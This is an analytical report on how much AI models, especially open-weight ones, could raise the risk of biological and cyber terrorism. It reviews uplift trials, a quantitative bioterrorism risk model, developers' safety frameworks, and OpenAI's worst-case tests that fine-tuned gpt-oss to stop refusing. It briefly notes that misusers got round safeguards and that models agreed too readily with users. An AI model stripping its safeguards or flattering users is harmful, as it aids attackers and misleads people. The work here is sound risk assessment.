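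Sceptics reason that terrorists look for tools that are cheap, easy to obtain and adaptable. This reasoning can also count against open release, because an open-weight model without safeguards has all three qualities, and a user who runs it privately has no account for a company to inspect. The largest models still need expensive hardware, and Boko Haram had little reason to switch while its hosted accounts worked. But misusers will have more reason to look for alternatives as developers improve the safeguards on hosted models.

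### What companies and police can't see

Nearly all the misusers described here used hosted models, but this is weak evidence that misusers prefer them. A company that hosts a model can search its records for dangerous requests, and police can ask it for a suspect's conversations. When somebody runs an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators learn about it only if they seize the machine and the user has kept the conversations. The victim of a cyber attack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

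Suppose 100 misusers rely on hosted models and another 100 on open ones, and investigators discover the AI use of 30% of the hosted group and 5% of the open group. The public record would contain 30 hosted cases and 5 open ones, and readers might wrongly conclude that hosted models attract six times as many misusers. In reality, misusers may prefer hosted models, as other users do, because they are convenient and usually better. The public record alone is not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from detection and how much from preference.

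Companies also see only part of what happens on hosted models. Boko Haram spread its questions over several platforms, so no single company could see the whole pattern. Neves notes that the misuse reports companies publish deal mostly with cybercriminals, which may reflect what their investigators look for. Companies also publish only selected cases, and before the Tumbler Ridge shooting the public had no way of knowing that OpenAI had banned the attacker. Outsiders cannot judge how well such bans identify future attackers without knowing how many people OpenAI had banned for similar conversations and how many of them later hurt anyone.

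People who get caught may be less competent than those who don't, which would bias the known cases. A careful plotter would avoid the obvious risk of typing a plan into an ordinary ChatGPT account. The bias is strongest for plots that police stop early. It is weaker for completed attacks, because investigators usually identify the attacker and search his or her devices. The least visible people are those who asked a model for help, found the work too hard and gave up, although they would tell researchers the most about the limits of AI assistance.

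### Why no mass-casualty case has appeared

No AI-assisted attack with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon is known. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a capable model.

| Possible explanation | What an open release would change |
|---|---|
| Very few people want to attack this way | Little, unless a great many people gain the ability |
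| Violent people find guns and explosives good enough | Little, until AI makes other weapons nearly as easy to use |
| Hosted models refuse to help, or developers ban the users | A lot, because users could avoid both safeguards |
| Models were too weak until recently | A lot, if the new model is strong enough |
| Would-be attackers lack materials, equipment or practice | Little, until those barriers fall as well |
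| Attempts are under way, or have failed unnoticed | Unknown |

The cases give some support to the first two explanations. Violent people with access to AI have mostly asked for help with familiar weapons, which fits organised groups' earlier reluctance to use contagious diseases. The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Trained users got round them for help with conventional weapons, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people gave up after a model refused their questions about biology. Researchers can test whether models were too weak, and whether practical barriers remain, by giving volunteers AI and measuring what they manage to do.

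There has been no such attack in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but that alone isn't yet strong evidence about the risk. If attacks came at random at a steady rate, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above 0.75 a year, or about one every 16 months. If only the past year's models were capable enough to matter, the record would rule out only a rate above three a year. Righetti put the current chance of a lone actor causing an epidemic at 0.15% a year. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, four years without such an epidemic would still be more likely than not.

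## How far AI assistance changes who could succeed

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, set both groups the same task and compare the results. The trials so far have found large gains in written work and little or no gain in laboratory work. Estimating the chance of an attack from these results also requires an assumption about who would try. Righetti assumes in his model of bioterrorism that trained people are more likely to try, while Amodei believes they are less likely. The model can be used to test how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

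### Helping novices and helping experts

A model can give many people skills that experts already have, or it can let experts do things that nobody could do before. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023. Righetti adopts it and focuses on the spread of existing skills. Lone novices are among the people least likely to succeed today, so a model has the most room to raise their chances.

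Small gains for novices can outweigh large gains for experts because there are far more novices. Righetti's pool of possible attackers has 20 million science graduates and only 150,000 biologists with doctorates. If a model raised the biologists' chance of making a dangerous virus in a good laboratory from 20% to 40%, another 30,000 people could do it. If it raised the graduates' chance from 1% to 11%, another 2 million could.

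Extending what the most capable people can do has more effect on the size of the harm. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI gives novices practical help and also makes it easier to identify a virus that would spread widely. The help with identifying a virus doesn't change the number of people who could succeed, and it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from about 1% to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

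Until recently, these two effects came from different software. Language models explain and combine what people already know, while biological design tools predict things like a protein's shape or a mutation's effect. A journalist writing for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in one tool's database and could make little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to start running these tools for people and explaining the results in ordinary language. Most of the tools are already open-source and have no safeguards, so a new open-weight language model could add to the risk simply by making them easier to use.

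### Planning and written problems

In 2023, researchers at RAND compared plans for biological attacks written with and without a language model and found no significant difference. Righetti reports that three-person teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 points out of 9, which counted as problematic on the graders' scale.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and some could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. Because the safeguards were off, the trials are a better guide to the help an open-weight model of similar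 ability would give than to the help an ordinary Claude customer would get.

Participants had two days, but a real attacker could spend months on a plan. With more time, the people with only the internet might have caught up. The graders also judged written plans, and a plan that looks good to an expert may still fail when a novice tries to carry it out.

An early 2026 study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio covered a wider range of written work. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

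Models also do well on questions meant to test practical experience. SecureBio wrote a test of laboratory troubleshooting problems that are hard even for virologists with internet access. Transformer reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggests that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they need years of practice to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, whereas a language model can hold them without that practice.

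According to Zhang, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well.

### Laboratory work

Correct instructions only help someone who can carry them out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone in both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. But the procedures were simple, and because nearly everyone succeeded, there was little room for Claude to improve the results.

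In early 2026, the non-profit Active Site published a much larger randomised trial. According to Transformer, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks using either a leading language model from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

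If the groups were equal in size, only about four or five people in each one finished. With so few, a real improvement of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Righetti's main scenario begins when AI enables ten more in every hundred science graduates to make a virus of moderate difficulty within three months. A ten-point gain would seldom produce two groups with such similar results, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of that level, though later models may have reached it.

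The written and laboratory results may differ because some skills are manual and hard to learn through a text conversation. Novices may also not know what to ask, or may miss wrong answers. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally helped experts do research faster but confused novices. The models agreed too readily with users, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. An expert can recognise these faults and correct for them. If this is typical, models were helping experts, who needed it least, before they could do much for anyone else.

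### What volunteers can't show

Trials of this size can't detect rare successes, which matter when millions of people have access to a model. If 76 volunteers all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. Among 20 million science graduates, that would be more than 700,000 people.

The trials also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Volunteers don't need to hide their work from neighbours or the police, and they don't try to release anything. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the biology. Volunteers who struggle can also quit without consequences, while an attacker might persist for a year or be too disturbed to follow instructions for a week.

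All of these trials studied novices. A trial of experts would be useful because people with advanced training may gain more from current models, and because Amodei and Righetti disagree about experts' motives. Zhang observes that question sets, expert testing and uplift trials each assume a different kind of attacker, so a reassuring result about one kind is little evidence about the others. He quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

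### From ability to yearly risk

Righetti's model covers one kind of attack, in which a lone actor, or a group of up to five people, makes and releases a virus that goes on to kill more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six numbers for each group of possible attackers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

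Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make a known virus with proper equipment and no interference. In 2024, twelve experts put that chance at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices, while a larger survey implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Righetti weighed these estimates and settled on 20% for the more skilled group and 1% for the less skilled.

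Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus would also obtain the materials, avoid the police and release it effectively. Righetti had no direct data on this, so he used other difficult crimes to set upper and lower limits. The upper limit comes from sophisticated heists, in which thieves succeeded 18 times out of 23 (78%). For the lower limit, he used the 32 recorded plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two of which (6%) injured the target.

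The table gives Righetti's central inputs and the results of multiplying them. "With AI" means models have become good coaches for both the laboratory work and the planning. He assumes that one release in five leads to an epidemic, with or without AI.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
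| Laboratory success today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Able people today | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Able people with AI | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic today | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
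| Yearly chance of an epidemic with AI | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% |

For biologists today, 150,000 people × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make about 0.006 attempts a year. One in five attempts would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.12%.

In the model, the chance that someone in the three groups succeeds in a given year is about 0.17% today. Biologists account for 70% of that chance, although they are less than a thousandth of the people modeled. With AI, the total rises to about 1.4%, and 63% of it comes from science graduates, a very large group with a general scientific education. The biologists' share falls to 18%.

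Righetti's published totals, 0.15% and about 1.0%, are slightly lower because they come from 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of possible values. The difference is larger for deaths. He gives 2.5 million as the average toll of such an epidemic, which implies about 4,300 deaths a year today and 34,000 with AI. His headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 appear to be the medians of the simulations. The average is higher because a few simulations produce very many deaths.

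In Righetti's model, operational success stays the same in the AI scenario even though AI helps with planning. Someone who can make a virus unaided is probably unusually careful and determined, and so better than most people at the rest of the job too. Many of the people who could do it only with AI would be less capable, and Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

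These estimates leave out any new safeguards a developer might add, so they are closer to the risk from an open-weight release than to the risk from a well-guarded hosted model.

### Why Righetti expects experts to try more often

Righetti assumes that biologists attempt attacks at ten times the rate of science graduates and thirty times the rate of everyone else, because biologists, such as Bruce Ivins, are more likely to think of a biological attack and to succeed at one.

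Righetti also used a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) what share of experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. The typical answer was about one in 100,000 for experts and one in 10 million for non-experts. Righetti thought many of the answers were too high and treated them as upper limits. His own figure for biologists is about one-thirtieth of the survey's.

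His estimate for science graduates was 0.03 attempts per million people a year. Past plots involving biological and similar weapons suggested a rate of about 0.01, and a comparison with other rare violence suggested about 0.1. His estimate is roughly the geometric mean of the two. His rate for biologists is not based on a comparable calculation.

Neither of his reasons contradicts Amodei's claim that trained people tend to have stable lives. Biologists could be less likely than other people to want to kill and still be more likely to attempt this kind of attack, if the few who did want to kill nearly always thought of using biology. Suppose one biologist in 10 million wants to commit mass murder, and half of those would choose a virus. Among everyone else, suppose one person in a million wants to, and one in 100 of those would choose a virus. Biologists would then be a tenth as likely to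 want to commit mass murder but five times as likely to attempt it with a virus, at 0.05 per million compared with 0.01.

The historical record isn't enough to determine how often biologists try. At Righetti's rate, the world's 150,000 biologists with doctorates would make about one serious attempt every 22 years. Even if investigators discovered every attempt, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 25 years. At a rate a hundred times lower, there would be one attempt every 2,200 years, and the record would probably look the same.

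### If experts are the least likely to try

Changing only the attempt rate for biologists is enough to represent Amodei's view in the model. The table shows the result if biologists try ten times as often as science graduates (Righetti's assumption), equally often, or a tenth as often.

| Attempts per million biologists a year | Yearly chance today | Yearly chance with AI | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
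| 0.3 | 0.17% | 1.38% | 1.20 points | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0.06% | 1.16% | 1.09 points | 18 |
| 0.003 | 0.05% | 1.14% | 1.08 points | 21 |

Today's risk is more than two-thirds lower in the bottom row than in the top row, but the risk with AI is only about a sixth lower. AI multiplies the risk by 8 if experts are the most dangerous group and by 21 if they are the safest. The multiple is larger in Amodei's version mainly because today's risk is smaller there. The increase in percentage points, which is the better measure of marginal risk, hardly changes, so once AI can coach novices this well, a developer would face about the same added risk whichever view of experts is right.

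The assumed attempt rate matters far more for a model that helps only experts. If AI doubled the biologists' laboratory success and did nothing for anyone else, it would add 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic at Righetti's attempt rate, but only about 0.001 points at the lowest rate in the table. The laboratory trial and the expert tests suggest that the models of 2025 and early 2026 were nearer to this case than to Righetti's scenario. A developer's decision about whether to publish such a model would depend heavily on its view of biologists' motives, which would matter much less once a model could teach novices.

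The table keeps the attempt rates of the other two groups fixed, but with AI the yearly chance depends largely on those rates. If they were ten times higher, the yearly chance with AI would be above 10%. They could also be lower. An appendix to Righetti's report ends with a rate of one attempt per billion people a year, 30 times lower than the one he uses for science graduates. If that rate applied to everyone without a doctorate, and doubled with AI as he assumes, AI would raise the yearly chance only from 0.12% to 0.30%, and biologists would account for four-fifths of the higher figure. Their motive would then matter a great deal even with AI, because cutting their rate to 0.003 would lower the chance from 0.30% to 0.06%.

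Without the doubling of attempts, the chance with AI is about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. But a doubling may be too small if difficulty is the main thing that puts people off. AI raises the graduates' laboratory success to 11%, more than halfway to the biologists' current 20%. If graduates then tried as often as Righetti thinks biologists do, the total chance would be almost 5% a year. His own tests show a similar interaction. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million kept them below 33,000, but doing both took them above 100,000.

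Righetti also assumes that an attack by a novice would be as likely to start an epidemic, and as deadly, as one by an expert. Some reviewers of his estimates disagreed. One expected that biologists with doctorates could cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than science graduates, because they would choose a more dangerous virus and handle it properly. If each epidemic caused by a biologist killed 100 times as many people, biologists would account for about 95% of expected deaths even with AI. Cutting their attempt rate to 0.003 would then prevent almost all of those deaths. Whether experts' motives still matter once AI is capable therefore depends on how much of their skill novices can get from it. If a model only helped novices make poor weapons, experts would remain the main danger.

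### What reviewers and forecasters expected

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to read a draft and give their own figures. The table compares their figures with his and with answers to the most similar questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The ranges shown are 90% ranges or, for the reviewers, the middle of the ranges they gave.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic today | Yearly chance with AI |
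|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | about 0.3% | about 2% |

The middle estimates are quite close, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The survey is a more independent check because its respondents hadn't seen his estimates, though its questions differed from his. Righetti thinks the survey's figure for today is higher partly because it includes epidemics that begin with laboratory accidents.

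The specialists expected AI to have a smaller effect than he did. Their middle estimate of the number of people who could succeed rose from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI assistance, a little under fivefold, compared with elevenfold in his simulations. One reviewer didn't believe AI would solve the technical problems for a lone actor. Another thought its effect on biological threats might be greater than most people expected.

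Reviewers also disagreed about how ability correlates with motive. Four assumed that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and one of them reasoned that such people tend to be financially successful and less drawn to religious extremism. The claim about religious extremism is doubtful, given the high share of engineers among violent Islamists. Two reviewers argued that people with technical degrees were more likely to become radicalised. One comment was that the personalities common among senior scientists might make them more susceptible, and another was that cuts in American science funding might have made radicalisation more common than in the past.

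The survey's answers are hard to reconcile. If one biologist in 100,000 tried each year, Righetti's other inputs would give biologists alone a 4% yearly chance of causing an epidemic. That is more than ten times the total risk respondents gave when asked about epidemics directly. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try. People seem to find it very hard to tell tiny probabilities apart, even when they know the subject well.

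### The least certain inputs

Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people and the deadliness of epidemics, moderate for operational success, and poor for the other three inputs: laboratory success, the attempt rate and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

Laboratory success should be the easiest of the three to improve. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. The survey's middle estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few people would persist that long, but those willing to work for at least six months accounted for 85% of the expected successes. This suggests that, to have a large effect, AI would have to help people who now give up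 after a few months. A three-month trial could measure that directly.

Righetti describes a trial that would give 100 science graduates three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory. Presumably, half would use the best available models without refusals, and the others would have the internet and models no better than those of 2023. Success would mean producing a working virus that is moderately difficult to make. The Active Site trial tested shorter pieces of laboratory work, so it measures the input to his model only indirectly.

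The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is harder to study, because a direct test would be far too dangerous. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that some known virus design could start one, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose it and an 80% chance that it would then spread. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Survey answers about whether a suitable design exists fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so their average would match almost nobody's opinion. He gave those answers little weight and relied mostly on private conversations with experts.

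He also gives three different figures in different places for operational success among people without a doctorate: 26%, 33% and 50%. Depending on which is used, the yearly chance with AI ranges from 1.1% to 2.0%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about motive. His summary labels the operational success figure as the share of attackers who would be caught, but his calculations use it as the share who would succeed.

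The attempt rate has the widest range. For biologists, Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.03 to 3 per million people a year, a factor of 100, as does his range for science graduates. Uplift trials can't narrow it. The lowest rate in the recalculation, 0.003 for biologists, falls below Righetti's range, so he and Amodei disagree by more than Righetti's stated uncertainty allows. Anthropic relies on working with governments because, it says, they know more than companies do about the plans and intentions of potential attackers. Without that information, a developer can measure what its model teaches a volunteer far more precisely than it can estimate how many people would use that knowledge to attack.

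## How developers' release decisions describe the misuser

Developers can't count the people who would use a model to carry out an attack, so they base release decisions mostly on what the model could help someone do. They still have to decide what kind of person to consider. Most of the thresholds that trigger safeguards refer to a kind of person the model might help. The choice of baseline also depends on the person, because help that an expert already has may be new to a novice. Testers have to choose how much money, time and technical skill to spend on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities, and whether to recruit students or specialists for a trial. Whoever approves the release then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

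### Whom the safety frameworks describe

Zhang collected the descriptions of misusers in twelve developers' safety frameworks, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table gives the wording used by five of the largest developers.

| Developer and date | Biological and similar weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice" actors; for new threats, "an expert" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
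| Anthropic, April 2026 | people with "basic technical backgrounds"; for new weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | no description |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta, April 2026 | from "low and moderate skill actors" to a well-resourced group of "high-skilled actors" | no misuser, but a comparison with what "human expert teams" could find in a month or more |
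| Microsoft, February 2025 | people with a technical education, and experts with doctorates | from a "low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, came close to the highest threshold for hacking.

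OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must stop developing a Critical one until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic also distinguishes between people with basic training, who might make known weapons, and expert teams, who might develop new ones.

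This pairing leaves out the expert who uses a model to make a known weapon more quickly or reliably. The omission matters because biologists with doctorates account for 70% of today's risk in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning that the same kind of person couldn't cause the harm with existing tools. Helping an expert who can already make a weapon would not count. But Righetti estimates that such experts have only a 20% chance of success in the laboratory, so AI could still improve their chances a lot.

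Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from its models' help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights. This offers some reassurance only when the models are hosted, because nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has released openly.

Among the smaller developers, the coding company Magic describes the misuser in unusual detail, as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no misuser in either area. Zhang complains that developers who do describe one seldom explain what "well-resourced" means or where low skill ends and medium skill begins. If one company takes "well-resourced" to mean $50,000 and another takes it to mean $5 million, they will run very different tests.

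### What leaving out motive assumes

Developers describe misusers' skill and resources in much more detail than their motives. OpenAI mentions "terrorists", Magic describes a "malicious" actor, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 describes a "determined" one. Meta wants its tests to represent "competent, incentivized adversaries". These words show that the person wants to do harm, but not how many such people there are, what they hope to achieve or how long they would keep trying.

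A threshold written this way does not depend on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 11% for 20 million science graduates. It crosses a novice threshold regardless of how many of them try. If 0.03 in every million try each year, which is Righetti's estimate, the model adds about one successful attack every 17 years. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, it adds one every 1,700 years.

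Developers have good reasons to write thresholds like this. A company can test ability but not motive, and if a rule depended on a guess about motive, a company eager to release a model could easily bend it. When an attack might kill thousands of people, it is also sensible to assume that somebody among millions of users would want to carry it out.

Thresholds that leave out motive still depend on assumptions about it. A developer whose threshold starts with novices accepts the help that weaker models give experts. That is safe if few experts want to attack, as Amodei believes, or if experts gain little from AI. In testing, recent models have generally helped experts more than novices, so a developer that relies on a novice threshold is depending mainly on experts' good intentions.

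Using the same threshold for hosted and open-weight models also implies that the release method doesn't affect how often people attempt misuse. Some people may never try if they think a company will read their questions and call the police. Running an open-weight model on a private computer removes that fear.

Leaders of AI companies seem to worry about a more capable attacker than the novice described in their lower thresholds. *Behind the Curtain*, a July 2026 Axios article, reports that the danger they most often name in private is a deadly new pathogen. The attacker in this scenario has a state's backing or is a "well-resourced individual". Axios calls the scenario plausible rather than likely. It is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to its High one, so a model that stays below High because it can't teach novices may still deserve a separate test with experts.

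### Open-weight developers that have published little

None of the twelve frameworks comes from a developer in mainland China, although several of the best open-weight models do. Zhang finds that two major Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have disclosed little about whom they are guarding against. The developers with the least control over their models after release have therefore told the public the least about the misusers they expect.

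Test scores can't replace a description of the misuser. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks, which left Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat less able to exploit software flaws, but whether that is enough depends on who is misusing the model. A skilled hacker could probably finish many of the tasks the model failed, while a novice might not know why an attempt had gone wrong.

Some developers outside China also have gaps in their published safety assessments. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral, a leading French open-weight developer, had published a framework for moderating what users type but no further tests of dangerous abilities. They also found that Meta had released its newest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework.

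### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI described its assumed misuser in unusual detail when it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger model runs on a single high-end AI chip and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so hardware costs would prevent few people from using them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, was below the company's High threshold in biology, hacking and AI research. OpenAI then asked whether a misuser could bring the model up to High in biology or hacking by training it further, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

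In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a misuser with technical expertise and good facilities for training models, who could collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computing. They assumed that this misuser couldn't build an equally good model from scratch; someone who could would have little need of gpt-oss.

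This budget is generous for a terrorist. In a study of forty plots in Western Europe that Zhang cites, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacker described here is also very different from the novice in OpenAI's framework. The two descriptions are compatible because once a skilled person has retrained a model and shared it, a novice can download the altered copy. Wallace and colleagues therefore treat their test as a guide to the most help a novice could get.

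OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to stop refusing and to do better at biology or hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

In biology, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 or worse. In outside tests with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find outside the field, every model scored above roughly the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. But none matched the median expert at correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures.

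Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking, and no model could get through any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts while searching software for flaws in private, but that so many failures would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

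OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both areas. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and it released the gpt-oss models. Its argument didn't require an estimate of how often people would attempt misuse, because it had concluded that gpt-oss gave misusers little they didn't already have.

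That conclusion became easier to reach during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and adding them made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance. Because small advances add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The High threshold for biology helps with this because its 2021 baseline doesn't change when a rival releases a new model.

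The tests could have understated what a misuser might achieve. The training sets were fairly small, the supporting software was simple, and longer retraining on biology might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests may also have overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from outside reviewers. In response to one, it clarified its assumptions about misusers with few resources, but it left estimates of their future costs for later.

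The wording of the paper's conclusion changed between versions. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract for a 2026 conference, they wrote that the results had led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The tests alone can't support this larger claim, because they measured ability, and the amount of harm also depends on who tries to cause it.

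### Releases since gpt-oss

Later in 2025, OpenAI published two more open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which sort messages according to safety rules that a company writes for itself. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes them as retrained versions of gpt-oss, and heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* says they are meant for businesses, whose safety requirements vary widely. These versions probably added little risk, because anyone could already download and retrain the original models.

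OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its new products between late September and early November 2026. Other developers have kept publishing weights. Amazon cited customers' wish to control their AI when it released Ergo, and Moonshot said it had limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking capabilities.

OpenAI's hosted models are now far more capable than gpt-oss. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed it as the company's first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

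A model like Astra requires much less skill from its user, so the difference between novices and experts matters less and motive matters more. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, but a developer couldn't enforce them once the weights were published. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match Astra in hacking between January and April 2027.

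### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang wants developers to describe their assumed misuser before they test a model, so that readers can tell what the results apply to. His scheme has six attributes, five with five levels and one with four, which allows 12,500 profiles.

He based the levels partly on real cases. For planning time, he used 272 American terrorism cases. One in five took ten days or less to plan, and about a quarter took more than nine months. Most of these plotters took far longer than the two days volunteers had in Anthropic's planning trials.

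One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology. The table compares this person with an untrained loner, a profile made up for this report.

| Attribute | Untrained loner | Radicalised graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: skill in using and altering AI | Level 1: uses ordinary chatbots | Level 2: can run a model independently |
| Prior domain knowledge: expertise in the field the attack needs | Level 1: none | Level 3: some specific expertise |
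| Organisational capacity: people and how they work together | Level 1: alone | Level 1: alone |
| Operational infrastructure: equipment and facilities already available | Level 1: what any member of the public can use | Level 2: a shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity: money to buy what is missing | Level 2: $1,000 to $50,000 | Level 1: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon: how long the person will pursue the goal | Level 3: a week to a month | Level 4: one to six months |

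Suppose a new open-weight model gets results like those of gpt-oss. It knows more practical detail than most experts but is poor at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. If the misuser is a loner who will make many mistakes and can't find them without help, the model's weak troubleshooting is a good reason to think that release is safe. A researcher with a laboratory can find many of these mistakes and correct them there, but may lack some specialist knowledge and help with planning. The same results then count against release, because the model offers both.

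A developer comparing the danger from the two groups has to consider how often each would try, as well as how many people it contains. If 100 million people fit the loner's profile and the model raises their chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it adds 10,000 people who could succeed. It adds the same number if 100,000 people fit the researcher's profile and their chance rises by 10 points. The groups then pose the same added danger if they are equally likely to try. If researchers try a tenth as often as loners, loners account for about 91% of the added danger, and if researchers try ten times as often, they account for that share instead.

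Zhang's scheme can't show which of these is right, because none of its six attributes is motive. His researcher is "radicalised" only in the accompanying description, and the levels assigned to the researcher would also fit many harmless graduate students. Time horizon is the closest to motive, since someone who persists for months must want something badly, but it doesn't measure how many such people exist.

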